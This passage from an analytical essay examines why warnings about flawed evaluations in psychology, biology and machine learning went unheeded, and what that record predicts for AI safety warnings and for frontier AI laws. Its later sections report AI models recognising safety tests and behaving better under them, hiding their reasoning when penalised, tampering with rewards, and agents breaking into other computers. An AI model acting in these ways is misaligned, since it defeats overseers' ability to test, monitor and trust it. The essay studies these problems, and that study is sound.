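| Penalising written reasoning hides cheating | 2025 | Within 9 months | At once, as OpenAI's policy |

The cases also differ in what changed practice, where the fault reappeared and how well the warning has held up.

| Warning about | What prompted change | Where the fault reappeared | Was it right? |
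|---|---|---|---|
| Small samples | Failed replications of well-known results | Language research, 2020 | Yes |
| Mislabelled cells | One journal's rule | Laboratories' own stocks, 2024–2025 | Yes, though most lines were sound |
| Reused test sets | Organisers' own caution | Competitions with small test sets | Mostly not, for large test sets |
| Leaks in gene studies | Audits of published papers | About 30 fields | Yes, though some findings survived correction |
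| Photograph datasets | Larger datasets raised scores; testing changed little | Collections from across the web, 2024 | Yes about scores, too pessimistic about the datasets |
| Weak baselines | Repeated surveys and a shared evaluation | Recommender systems, 2019 | Yes about the papers, but neural search soon improved |
| Behaviour in tests | Models that could recognise a test | Newer models, 2026 | Partly; the evidence is thin |
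| Answers without the picture | The dataset's makers repaired it | Tests with video, 2025 | Yes, though knowledge explains some of the answers |
| Unintended rewards | Attacks on real computer systems | Coding and security tests, 2025–2026 | Mostly; evidence on frequency is mixed |
| Hospital clues | Failures during the pandemic, with little effect | COVID-19 models, 2020 | Yes |
| Leaked benchmark answers | OpenAI's audit of a coding benchmark | Agents that look answers up, 2026 | Yes, but not for every model |
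| Penalties on reasoning | OpenAI's own experiments | Training runs at three developers | Yes, in small experiments |

These twelve cases are not a random sample. Each required somebody to publish a warning and somebody else to record what followed, so the sample leaves out warnings that vanished and faults that researchers quietly fixed. Historians who looked harder would probably find earlier starting dates for several of the cases. The cases can therefore show that an explanation doesn't hold everywhere, but not how much of the delay it accounts for.

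### Rewards for high scores

Researchers with higher scores are more likely to publish, and heeding most of these warnings lowers scores. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that arranging experiments so that a new method looks best has sometimes become more rewarding than following decades of advice against it. This is also easy to do. In a comparison they cite of methods for predicting survival, almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on which datasets and metric the researchers chose and how they combined the scores.

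Lipton and Steinhardt explain in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* why reviewers often accept papers with strong results but weak arguments. Machine learning conferences judge a paper in a single round, so a reviewer who rejects one has no guarantee that the authors will fix the arguments or that the next reviewers will notice the flaws. Accepting the paper may therefore look like the best option.

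The way researchers are rewarded fits the small samples in psychology, the weak baselines in search and the leaks in gene studies. It also explains why vision researchers adopted larger datasets, which raised their scores, but seldom tested on other people's datasets, which lowered them. However, the organisers adopted the balanced set of questions about photographs even though it lowered scores. Competition for high scores should also have caused a lot of overfitting to ImageNet's test set over ten years, but there was very little. And three AI developers exposed their models' written reasoning to the reward system by accident, with no evident reason to want to.

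### Replacements for the old test

Researchers who accept a warning that a test is invalid lose a way of comparing methods, and may be unable to finish their papers without another test. Vision researchers often had no second dataset with matching labels, and many COVID-19 groups had no X-rays from a second hospital. By contrast, a repaired dataset soon followed the warning that models could answer questions about pictures without seeing the pictures, and practice changed quickly.

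Several warnings came with a usable tool and still had little effect. Cohen's tables, the DNA test for cell lines, and Armstrong and colleagues' website for finding strong baselines all added work to a routine that otherwise stayed the same. The repaired dataset, however, replaced the old one, so everyone who entered the competition had to use it.

Replacement benchmarks can also disappoint. A popular one is the dynamic benchmark, in which researchers alternate between training models and collecting new questions they get wrong, so the test gets harder as models improve. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

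### Different names for one fault

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Steinmann, Divo and colleagues found that researchers had studied the same fault separately under at least four names: the three in the title and "Clever Hans behaviour". Each of the seven earlier surveys they compared used only one of these names, and five covered a single area, such as medical images or language. They think this fragmentation has held the field back.

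They also separate two sources of shortcuts, using the example of a model that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds. Water birds spend more time on water, so a model could use the background as a clue even if the photographs were a perfectly fair sample of the world. A photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of water birds is a clue created by the way the pictures were collected. A fairer sample would remove the signature clue but not the background clue. People who knew the problem only as "dataset bias" could easily miss this difference and expect better data collection to fix both.

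Differences in terminology explain why a fault reappears in a new field much better than they explain delay within one. Leakage is the clearest example of a fault that one field after another discovered for itself. Psychologists all called the problem Cohen wrote about statistical power, and cell biologists all knew what contamination meant, but sharing a term didn't make either group act.

### Newcomers and old critiques

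Machine learning has grown so fast that many of its researchers arrived after the warnings. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, report that the number of papers submitted to and accepted by the field's journals and conferences rose more than fourfold between 2011 and 2021. They also find that the field neglects its own history. Lipton and Steinhardt add that growth weakens reviewing because each reviewer has more papers to read and a smaller share of reviewers are experienced. New reviewers may ask for a novel design and miss a subtle fault, while overworked experienced ones may fall back on a mental checklist.

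The COVID-19 models fit this explanation well, because many of their builders came from outside medicine and had probably never read about the pneumonia networks. Bassani's 2023 proposal for a website to share search results also fits well, because Bassani apparently didn't know that a similar site had failed.

The rapid growth does not easily explain the earlier cases, though, because Lipton and Steinhardt place its start around 2012. The faulty gene studies date from 2004, and the weak baselines in search from 1998 to 2008. General criticism is older still. In 1976 Drew McDermott accused artificial intelligence researchers of abandoning self-discipline, and warned that if they did not criticise themselves, "someone else will save us the trouble". In 1988 Paul Cohen and Adele Howe complained that researchers rarely published any evaluation of their systems' performance, and asked them to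 say when a system would fail.

Knowing an old critique didn't always help either. Thomas Dietterich already knew the story of the tank detector that learned to recognise the weather when his own classifier learned to recognise bubbles. Newcomers sometimes see what experts have overlooked. Three students found that models could label sentence pairs from the second sentence alone, two years before any research group published the result.

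### Visible progress

A complaint about a field's tests can seem petty when the field is advancing quickly. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that strong results make authors feel free to offer untested explanations and to leave out experiments that would show which part of a method worked. In 2018, for example, Gábor Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of improvements in language modelling that researchers had credited to new network designs, and found that the gains came from better tuning. A type of network that had hardly changed since 1997 topped the leaderboard once they tuned it properly.

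This explanation fits image recognition after 2012 and language models after 2020. It doesn't fit search, where authors kept using weak baselines while scores on a standard collection did not improve. It also doesn't fit psychology or cell biology, which had no leaderboards to track progress. For two of the safety warnings, progress shortened the delay. Reward hacking was mostly a source of funny stories, and evaluation awareness was a philosopher's argument, until more capable models made both a practical problem.

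### Control over the test

The standard way of testing models was itself once neglected. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention that Bill Highleyman set out many of its principles in his 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and shared his data with other researchers by post. The practice became the norm only in the late 1980s, when it was adopted by DARPA, which could require researchers to follow it because it funded much of their work.

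No outsider has comparable power over machine learning research now. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, point out that nothing holds researchers to account if a method fails to bring the benefits their papers promised. The people affected, along with journalists, regulators and scholars in other fields, have to learn the technical details and then discover the failure themselves. In medicine, new findings usually go through longer vetting before anyone applies them. Kou and colleagues are writing about promises of social benefit, but outsiders can't hold researchers to account for test scores either. For example, no outsider can make vision researchers report results on a second dataset.

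Of the six explanations, this one fits the most cases, but the word "outside" is misleading. The people who repaired the questions about photographs were insiders who had built the dataset. Kaggle could limit resubmissions because it ran the competitions. Both controlled a test that everybody had to use. Nobody had such control in psychology or cell biology, where authors whom one journal turned away could publish in another, as most of those with false cell lines did.

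Control alone isn't enough to end the delay. For decades, journal editors could have demanded larger samples but did not. The US Food and Drug Administration can reject a medical device but has no authority over the papers researchers publish about it. AI developers, who control their own training completely, still failed to notice that their reward systems were using the models' reasoning as input.

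### What ended the delay

Practice changed fastest where the owners of a test decided to change the test. Elsewhere, it tended to change when a fault began to hurt the people who could correct it. Each psychologist could assume that Cohen's calculation applied to someone else until replications of particular findings failed. AI developers had measured reward hacking for over a year before the summer of 2026, but they made their largest changes after their own agents broke into other people's computers.

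The COVID-19 models failed at least as publicly, but the way researchers test chest X-ray models seems to have changed little. Hospitals and patients would have suffered most of the harm from using the models, and the researchers who built them had already published. This comparison rests on a few cases, and the difference could have other causes. For instance, few of those researchers may have worked on X-rays again.

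A third kind of delay ended when something new made the warning useful. Bostrom's argument was premature in Stent's sense until models could recognise when they were being tested. In most of the other cases, the methods and reasoning were available from the start.

### Resistance to the author or to the kind of work

Mir and Ausloos summarise Bernard Barber's examples of resistance to discoveries as involving ideas that go against fashion, ideas from another specialism and authors without standing. Low standing explains little of the delay here. Gartler published in *Nature*, Torralba and Efros spoke at their field's leading conference, and OpenAI itself gave the warnings about contamination and written reasoning. The students who tested models on half of each sentence pair did lack standing, but their findings met no resistance because they never published them.

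The division between fields matters more. It probably kept many computer scientists from hearing the warning about pneumonia networks, and statisticians understood leakage in gene studies long before the biologists and doctors who relied on those studies.

Few researchers disputed the warnings, which are consistent with most textbooks, but the type of paper that contained them was unfashionable. Herrmann and colleagues quote Preetum Nakkiran and Mikhail Belkin, who observed in 2022 that machine learning conferences favour work that proves a theorem or improves an application. A careful experiment that does neither is hard to publish, because reviewers ask for a better score or a theoretical justification, even though the experiment was never meant to supply either.

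Publishing practices have begun to change. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, opened a separate section for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and newer journals accept attempts to reproduce earlier results. Herrmann and colleagues welcome these venues but doubt they are enough. One of the journals describes itself as a place for topics that mainstream venues may not yet accept, which suggests that those venues are still reluctant to publish some of this work.

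### The same faults across the field

*Are We Learning Yet?*, a paper by Liao, Taori and colleagues in that NeurIPS section, looked for evaluation failures across machine learning. It collected 107 papers that had examined how some part of the field tests its methods, and sorted the faults into two groups. Some faults, such as a badly tuned baseline, make a result wrong even on its own benchmark. Others prevent success on one benchmark from carrying over to another. The same faults kept appearing in image recognition, language, recommendation, reinforcement learning and other areas.

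In machine translation, for example, researchers commonly score a system by how closely its output matches a human translation. Settings that papers often leave out can change this score, called BLEU, by as much as 1.8 points, while the two best systems on one translation benchmark differed by 0.14. In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, 10% of the test pictures had duplicates in the training set, and removing them cut models' performance by up to 14%. Liao and colleagues also cite a 2020 study that confirmed Zech and colleagues' suspicion about collapsed lungs. Leaving out X-rays that showed a chest tube cut performance by over 20% on clinically relevant groups of images.

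Liao and colleagues searched for critical papers, so they can show that the faults are widespread but not how common they are. But they drew one random sample, of 103 papers from 2016 to 2021. These papers used 4.1 datasets on average, though more than 65% used three or fewer. Even using several datasets may not address Torralba and Efros's criticism, since researchers often train a new model on each one.

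Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, come closer to measuring how common the faults are in tests of language models. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a benchmark, and 29 experts read those papers. Only 16.0% of the 445 used a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty to compare models.

The omission matters because many differences between models are small. If a benchmark has 500 questions and two models each get about 70% right, each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a three-point lead could easily be luck.

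Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure appeared in 53.4% of the papers. Bean and colleagues counted even authors who merely suggested that their design better reflected users' needs. In 39% of cases, the authors had chosen at least some questions because they were easy to obtain, which can distort a test in ways that are hard to spot. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on its questions is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

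The percentages are approximate. When a second expert read 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts presumably found it easier to agree on whether a paper contained a statistical test than on whether its central concept was well defined.

### Forgotten concerns and conference checklists

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) asked in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* whether researchers working on language software had stopped discussing some of the old problems. They searched two databases for papers about evaluation, read the titles or abstracts of about 5,000, and kept 194. They added 63 from the reference lists of those papers. The 257 papers date from 1981 to 2024.

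Dhar and colleagues drew up a list of 22 concerns from their reading. Two language models labelled each paper with the concerns it addressed, and a third settled their 40 disagreements. The researchers then checked every label against the paper. Seven concerns had no papers from 2022 to 2024, including artifacts (the researchers' term for the clues that make shortcuts possible), the choice of statistical test, and the choice of sample size and significance threshold. The share of papers about reproducibility rose from 1.7% before 2022 to 15.0%.

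The count of zero for artifacts can't be right for the literature as a whole, since Steinmann and colleagues published a long survey of shortcuts in 2024. Dhar and colleagues' method could have undercounted papers on artifacts in several ways. They searched for words like "evaluation" and "benchmark", which a paper about "spurious correlations" might not use prominently. They also left out papers that mainly presented something new, such as a dataset, without sustained criticism of existing practice. They preferred to give each paper a single label, so a paper on shortcuts in a badly designed benchmark might count only as a paper on design. And reference lists can only lead to older work.

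The recent period also contains only 80 papers. If 2% of all such papers addressed a particular concern, a sample of 80 would include none of them about one time in five (0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20). With 22 concerns, a few are likely to be missing from the sample even if interest in them has not changed. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their findings describe only the papers they reviewed.

Their analysis of conference checklists doesn't depend on that sample. Researchers who submit a paper to NeurIPS or to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) must answer a list of questions about how they did the work. The ACL checklist covers 8 of the 22 concerns and the NeurIPS checklist covers 6.

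| Concern | ACL checklist | NeurIPS checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test measure the intended ability? | No | No |
| Could clues in the data allow shortcuts? | No | No |
| Are the baselines and controls fair? | No | No |
| Has the model been exposed to the test data? | Yes | No |
| Are the statistical tests reliable? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the sample size and significance threshold adequate? | No | No |

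Dhar and colleagues counted a concern as covered if a question dealt with any part of it, so even these totals may overstate the checklists' coverage. Including a question also doesn't guarantee a good answer. Both checklists have questions about statistical reliability, yet Bean and colleagues found statistical tests or uncertainty estimates in only 16% of benchmark papers, although some of those papers may predate the current questions. Still, a conference checklist is one of the few things nearly every author has to complete, and neither of these has questions about shortcuts or baselines, the subjects of some of the field's best-known warnings.

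### The defence of shared tests

Some researchers think the culture behind these faults is also responsible for the field's success. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) attributes machine learning's rapid progress to the combination of shared data, shared code and public competitions. A researcher can rerun another group's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, then change something and see whether the score improves. Donoho thinks this combination mattered more than any one invention, including deep learning. Public challenges had already brought older techniques from poor to human-level performance on data such as faces, fingerprints and voices.

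The history of search research gives this argument some support. The field had shared test collections but no lasting public record of results, and it made little measurable progress for years. Donoho argues that a field needs all the ingredients together. But easy sharing also spreads faults, as it did with the children's X-rays in the COVID-19 studies. Donoho also remarks that the new way of working "erases memories of much that came before", which could include warnings.

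Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder algorithm to reduce overfitting, defends benchmarks but accepts many of the complaints about them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the usual complaints, including narrow research goals, gaming and poor transfer to the real world. In an earlier talk, *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024), Hardt conceded that researchers know little about the benchmarks they have relied on since the 1980s, but presented results that contradict common beliefs about their faults.

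One such belief is that a good test needs carefully checked answers. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that when the people labelling the data are unreliable, the best policy for a benchmark is to collect only one label per example. Suppose there is money for 3,000 labels on a yes-or-no test, and each label is right 80% of the time. Model A is truly right on 80% of examples and model B on 75%, and the two disagree on 20% of examples.

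- With 3,000 examples and one label each, wrong labels shrink the expected gap between the models from 5 points to 3. The standard error of the gap is about 0.8 points, so the gap is 3.7 standard errors wide.
- With 1,000 examples and a majority vote of three labels, 89.6% of the labels are right and the expected gap is about 4 points. But with fewer examples the standard error is 1.4 points, so the gap is only 2.8 standard errors wide.

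The carelessly labelled test is more likely to identify the better model, provided that the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes. However, it measures each model's accuracy less well, since A appears to be right 68% of the time instead of 80%.

Much of the disagreement about benchmarks stems from this difference between ranking models and measuring them. A researcher choosing between two designs needs only the ranking, which hardly changed on the new ImageNet test or in the audit of 18 image benchmarks. Ignoring some warnings was reasonable for this purpose. Liao and colleagues list other benchmarks on which years of reuse caused little or no overfitting, including the Netflix Prize for film recommendations, although nearly all the evidence concerns classification.

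The defence doesn't apply to faults that help some methods more than others. Leakage favoured complex models of civil war, weak baselines favoured new search methods, and contamination favoured some language models over others. A ranking also doesn't help a hospital that needs to know how often a model will miss pneumonia.

Lipton and Steinhardt discuss another reason to tolerate some carelessness. The 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant on ImageNet combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary. Those tests would have taken a lot of computing at the time, and might not have been worth making other researchers wait for the paper. Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's draft compared research to training a neural network, where many quick, noisy steps often reach a good result sooner than a few exact ones.

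Lipton and Steinhardt accept that an important idea should not wait for a perfect experiment, but they argue that most of the checks they ask for need only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing. This argument is convincing for a blind baseline, which takes an afternoon, but less so for a test at a second hospital, which may take months to arrange.

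## What the record predicts for safety warnings

Being ignored is not evidence that a warning about AI is right. Cohen and Gartler waited decades for their fields to act on good warnings, but researchers ignore bad warnings too, and probably more often.

Suppose researchers publish 100 warnings, 30 of them valid, and their colleagues ignore 60% of the valid ones and 90% of the invalid ones. These rates are invented, but the same calculation works with any others.

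| | Valid | Invalid | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 18 | 63 | 81 |
| Heeded | 12 | 7 | 19 |

Of the 81 ignored warnings, 18 (22%) are valid, compared with 30% of all the warnings and 63% of the heeded ones, so being ignored is mild evidence that a warning is wrong. It would be evidence that a warning is right only if people ignored valid warnings more often than invalid ones. That could happen, since a valid warning may threaten more published results than an invalid one, but nobody has measured either rate.

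People who look back for neglected warnings will find some of the 18 true ones and hardly any of the 63 false ones, because there is little to write about a false warning that everyone ignored. This is probably one reason nearly all the well-known warnings in psychology, biology and machine learning proved at least partly right.

### False alarms about health and the environment

Environmental regulation has a longer record of disputed warnings. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of cases in which governments failed to act on such warnings. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

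In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They took most of the cases from a few books and websites, and checked each one against scientific reviews.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
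| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulators acted and the risk was not real | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But the last row is short partly because they counted a case only if regulators had taken measures and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism is not among the four, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That false alarm came from a study of 12 children. Large studies found no such link, and 10 of the 12 authors withdrew their support for the finding, but vaccination rates in Britain had already fallen. The figure therefore measures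 how often governments regulated needlessly rather than how often warnings were wrong, and it may reflect the caution of regulators more than the quality of the warnings they received.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also objected to how an earlier version of the study decided that a risk was real. That version sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and disputed statistical associations as established causes. Cox argued that a nonexistent risk could pass as real under such criteria. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that the sorting is partly subjective. If all 32 unsettled risks turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to 36.

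The list is also biased in the opposite direction, because it consists of alarms that critics had picked out as false. Even if Cox is right about several of the 28 real risks, the critics were wrong about acid rain and the ozone layer.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University started from a more neutral list of 31 alarms about technology and health that had become public controversies between 1948 and 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book on them, 18 (58%) proved valid and 13 did not. If the same share of warnings were valid in the invented example, 48% of the ignored warnings would be valid instead of 22%. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting share, which nobody knows for warnings about AI.

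Mazur found that an alarm was more often true if it came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution than if it came from a government official or an advocacy group. Alarms were also more often true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other threats. How much sources or journalists hyped an alarm made no difference. These signs conflict for AI, because many warnings come from established laboratories but arrive among dozens of others. Mazur's thirty-one cases are also too few for firm rules, and Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT was true despite having neither sign.

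### Five predictions

The explanations for past delays help in judging current warnings only if they lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The record suggests five such predictions about the developers of leading models and the people who test them.

| Prediction | What would refute it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Developers will usually report a fault in their safety tests without letting it change a release. | In most cases where a developer reports that a model often recognises safety tests, it delays or restricts the model for that reason. |
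| A repair to one safety test will not carry over to the next. | Audits of new safety tests from several makers find that nearly all had checked for the known faults before release. |
| Rules and visible harm will change practice more than further papers will. | Several rival developers make a check routine because of a paper, with no law or incident to prompt them. |
| Developers will add new tests more readily than they withdraw old reassurances. | Developers regularly raise the published risk rating of a model after a test behind the rating proves unsound. |
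| A test with one owner will change within months, while changes that rivals must agree on will take years. | Competing developers adopt a common measure of evaluation awareness by the end of 2027, or the owners of major safety tests leave demonstrated faults in place for years. |

The prediction about releases follows from developers' incentives. A developer may gain credit for candour by reporting a fault, but it loses revenue by holding back a finished model. Anthropic rated the risk of Claude Mythos 5.2 as low despite its doubts about evaluation awareness, which fits this pattern. That may have been the right decision, and the prediction does not imply otherwise.

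The best reason to expect that fixes to one test won't carry over to the next comes from tests of ability. Newer image and video benchmarks again had predictable answers, and OpenAI replaced one faulty coding benchmark with another. Safety testers may do better, because fewer groups build safety tests and many of those groups know one another.

The record is more mixed on whether rules and visible harm change practice. Failed replications and attacks by AI agents did change it, but the failure of the COVID-19 models changed little. OpenAI's rule against penalising written reasoning came from its own experiments. The new state laws offer a partial test. They require incident reports but do not mention evaluation awareness, so one can compare how quickly developers improve at reporting incidents and at building tests that models can't recognise. The comparison won't be clean, because reporting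 incidents is also much easier.

Biologists seldom corrected papers on mislabelled cells, even when they knew about the problem, and an AI developer has more to lose than they did by admitting that a model already in use is riskier than the developer had said. OpenAI did stop using SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark measured programming ability, and withdrawing a safety result would hurt a developer more.

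Ownership of the test fitted more past cases than any other explanation. But a body that owns a test also tends to be small, expert and interested in the result, so ownership is easy to confuse with those traits. If the UK AI Security Institute keeps repairing its own tests quickly, the cause could be ownership or any of those traits.

### How safety warnings differ

Cohen could not make other psychologists recruit more participants, but many current safety warnings come from companies that can change the training they are warning about. These companies also have evidence that nobody else can see, such as training records, and they decide how much of it to publish. Because they have products to sell, their reports are not quite the "normal scientific research" that Mazur found more reliable. Commercial interests could lead them to play down a danger or exaggerate how powerful their models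 are.

The lags also look shorter, and the first tests came only months after the warning about written reasoning. But models change faster than datasets did. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Mythos 5.2 in November, with at least two models in between. In that time a test can become useless even if nobody changes it. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was being tested, which its predecessor did not. When researchers replaced ImageNet's test pictures, the old classifiers stayed the same.

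Outsiders also have legal powers that they lacked in the earlier cases. Several authorities can now demand documents from an AI developer, whereas none could require a search researcher to use a fair baseline.

### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When these developers release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

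The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses the tests. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer can comply by describing a weak test and running it as described.

The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break this rule if it published a reassuring result while knowing that the model had recognised the test. A developer that had never checked would probably not be in breach, because the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In some cases, this exemption could give developers a reason not to check.

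California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the definition concerns actual deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception inside a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Without that exception, a developer with a good test would have to report every deception it provoked and might prefer a worse test. The exception applies only to actual tests of this kind, so it would not cover deception by a model that misidentified another situation as one.

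New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. Under the amending bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), that period can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A reporting deadline does not make a developer notice an incident sooner, and OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that an earlier version of the act required outside audits but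 the final one does not.

Illinois restored that idea in Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Developers must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), which is small for companies with revenue above $500 million.

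A compliance audit can establish that a developer ran the tests it promised without establishing that those tests measure anything useful. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits more ambitiously, as a way to make companies show that their risk management processes work as intended. On that reading, an auditor could object that a risk assessment doesn't work if the model can detect that it is being tested. Whether auditors raise such objections will depend largely on how the first ones understand their job.

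The European Union's AI Act is more specific about testing. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and must report serious incidents without undue delay. Under a 2025 code of practice, evaluations should have internal and external validity, which roughly means that a result should be correct for the test itself and also hold outside it.

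| Law | Testing | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer describes and follows its own methods | 15 days | No required audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours | No required audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | 72 hours | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | State-of-the-art evaluation | Without undue delay | The European Commission can evaluate models itself |

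None of the three state laws requires a valid test. The European rules come closest, but developers can choose whether to sign the code. If models can recognise even state-of-the-art tests, a developer can use them and still learn little about how its model will behave in use.

### Measured faults and events nobody has seen

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that the earlier warnings have much bearing on AI safety. Pfungst measured how often the horse failed when nobody present knew the answer, and Zech and colleagues measured how well a network recognised the hospital. But some safety warnings are forecasts that nobody can check on a second dataset, because they are about events nobody has seen, such as an AI system escaping human control and killing large numbers of people.

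Expert agreement cannot reliably replace such a check. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base caught a new strain of swine flu, and one died. Hansen and Tickner describe how well the outbreak fitted three widely held theories about flu. It came at the right point in the season, about when one theory expected the next epidemic, and nearly sixty years after the great epidemic of 1918, when another expected dangerous strains to return. The US government set aside $135 million for vaccines and immunised 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths.

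Safety warnings may also rest on invalid tests. In 1977 the US required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it does not have this effect in people. Much of the evidence that models might do serious harm comes from simulations and from tasks designed to elicit harmful behavior. These results may not carry over to ordinary use, just as the rat results did not carry over to people.

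These are good objections, but they apply to some safety warnings more than others. Researchers can already measure whether a model recognises a test, or whether a penalty makes it hide its reasoning. Warnings about these behaviours are ordinary validity warnings, and the older cases are a fair guide to how people will respond. Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is a separate question, and psychology's fifty years of using small samples can't help answer it.

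Some dangers that begin as speculation are also later observed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" speculated in 2016 that agents might tamper with their own rewards, and by July 2026 this had happened. But it would be a mistake to treat that success as typical, because somebody choosing examples in 2026 will naturally remember the forecast that came true, just as historians remember the 18 valid warnings and forget the 63.

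A good result on an invalid safety test gives little reason to expect safety. The test's invalidity doesn't make a catastrophe more likely and isn't evidence of danger, but a developer that cites the test to support a release is relying on reassurance it doesn't have. Polanyi could defend the chemists who had ignored his theory partly because ignoring it did little harm. That defence is weaker when the people who doubt a warning are also releasing the product it concerns.

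How much evidence a warning needs also depends on what people would have to do in response. Reading a hundred training episodes to see whether the reward system received a model's reasoning takes a few hours, so even a doubtful warning can justify it. Halting AI development would mean giving up vastly more, so it requires much stronger evidence.

In 1976 one member of the committee advising on swine flu proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed this during a break and rejected it, because people could fall ill and die before the vaccine reached them. A developer that plans to hold back a model only once its tests show danger has a similar problem, because the plan works only if the tests would show the danger in time.
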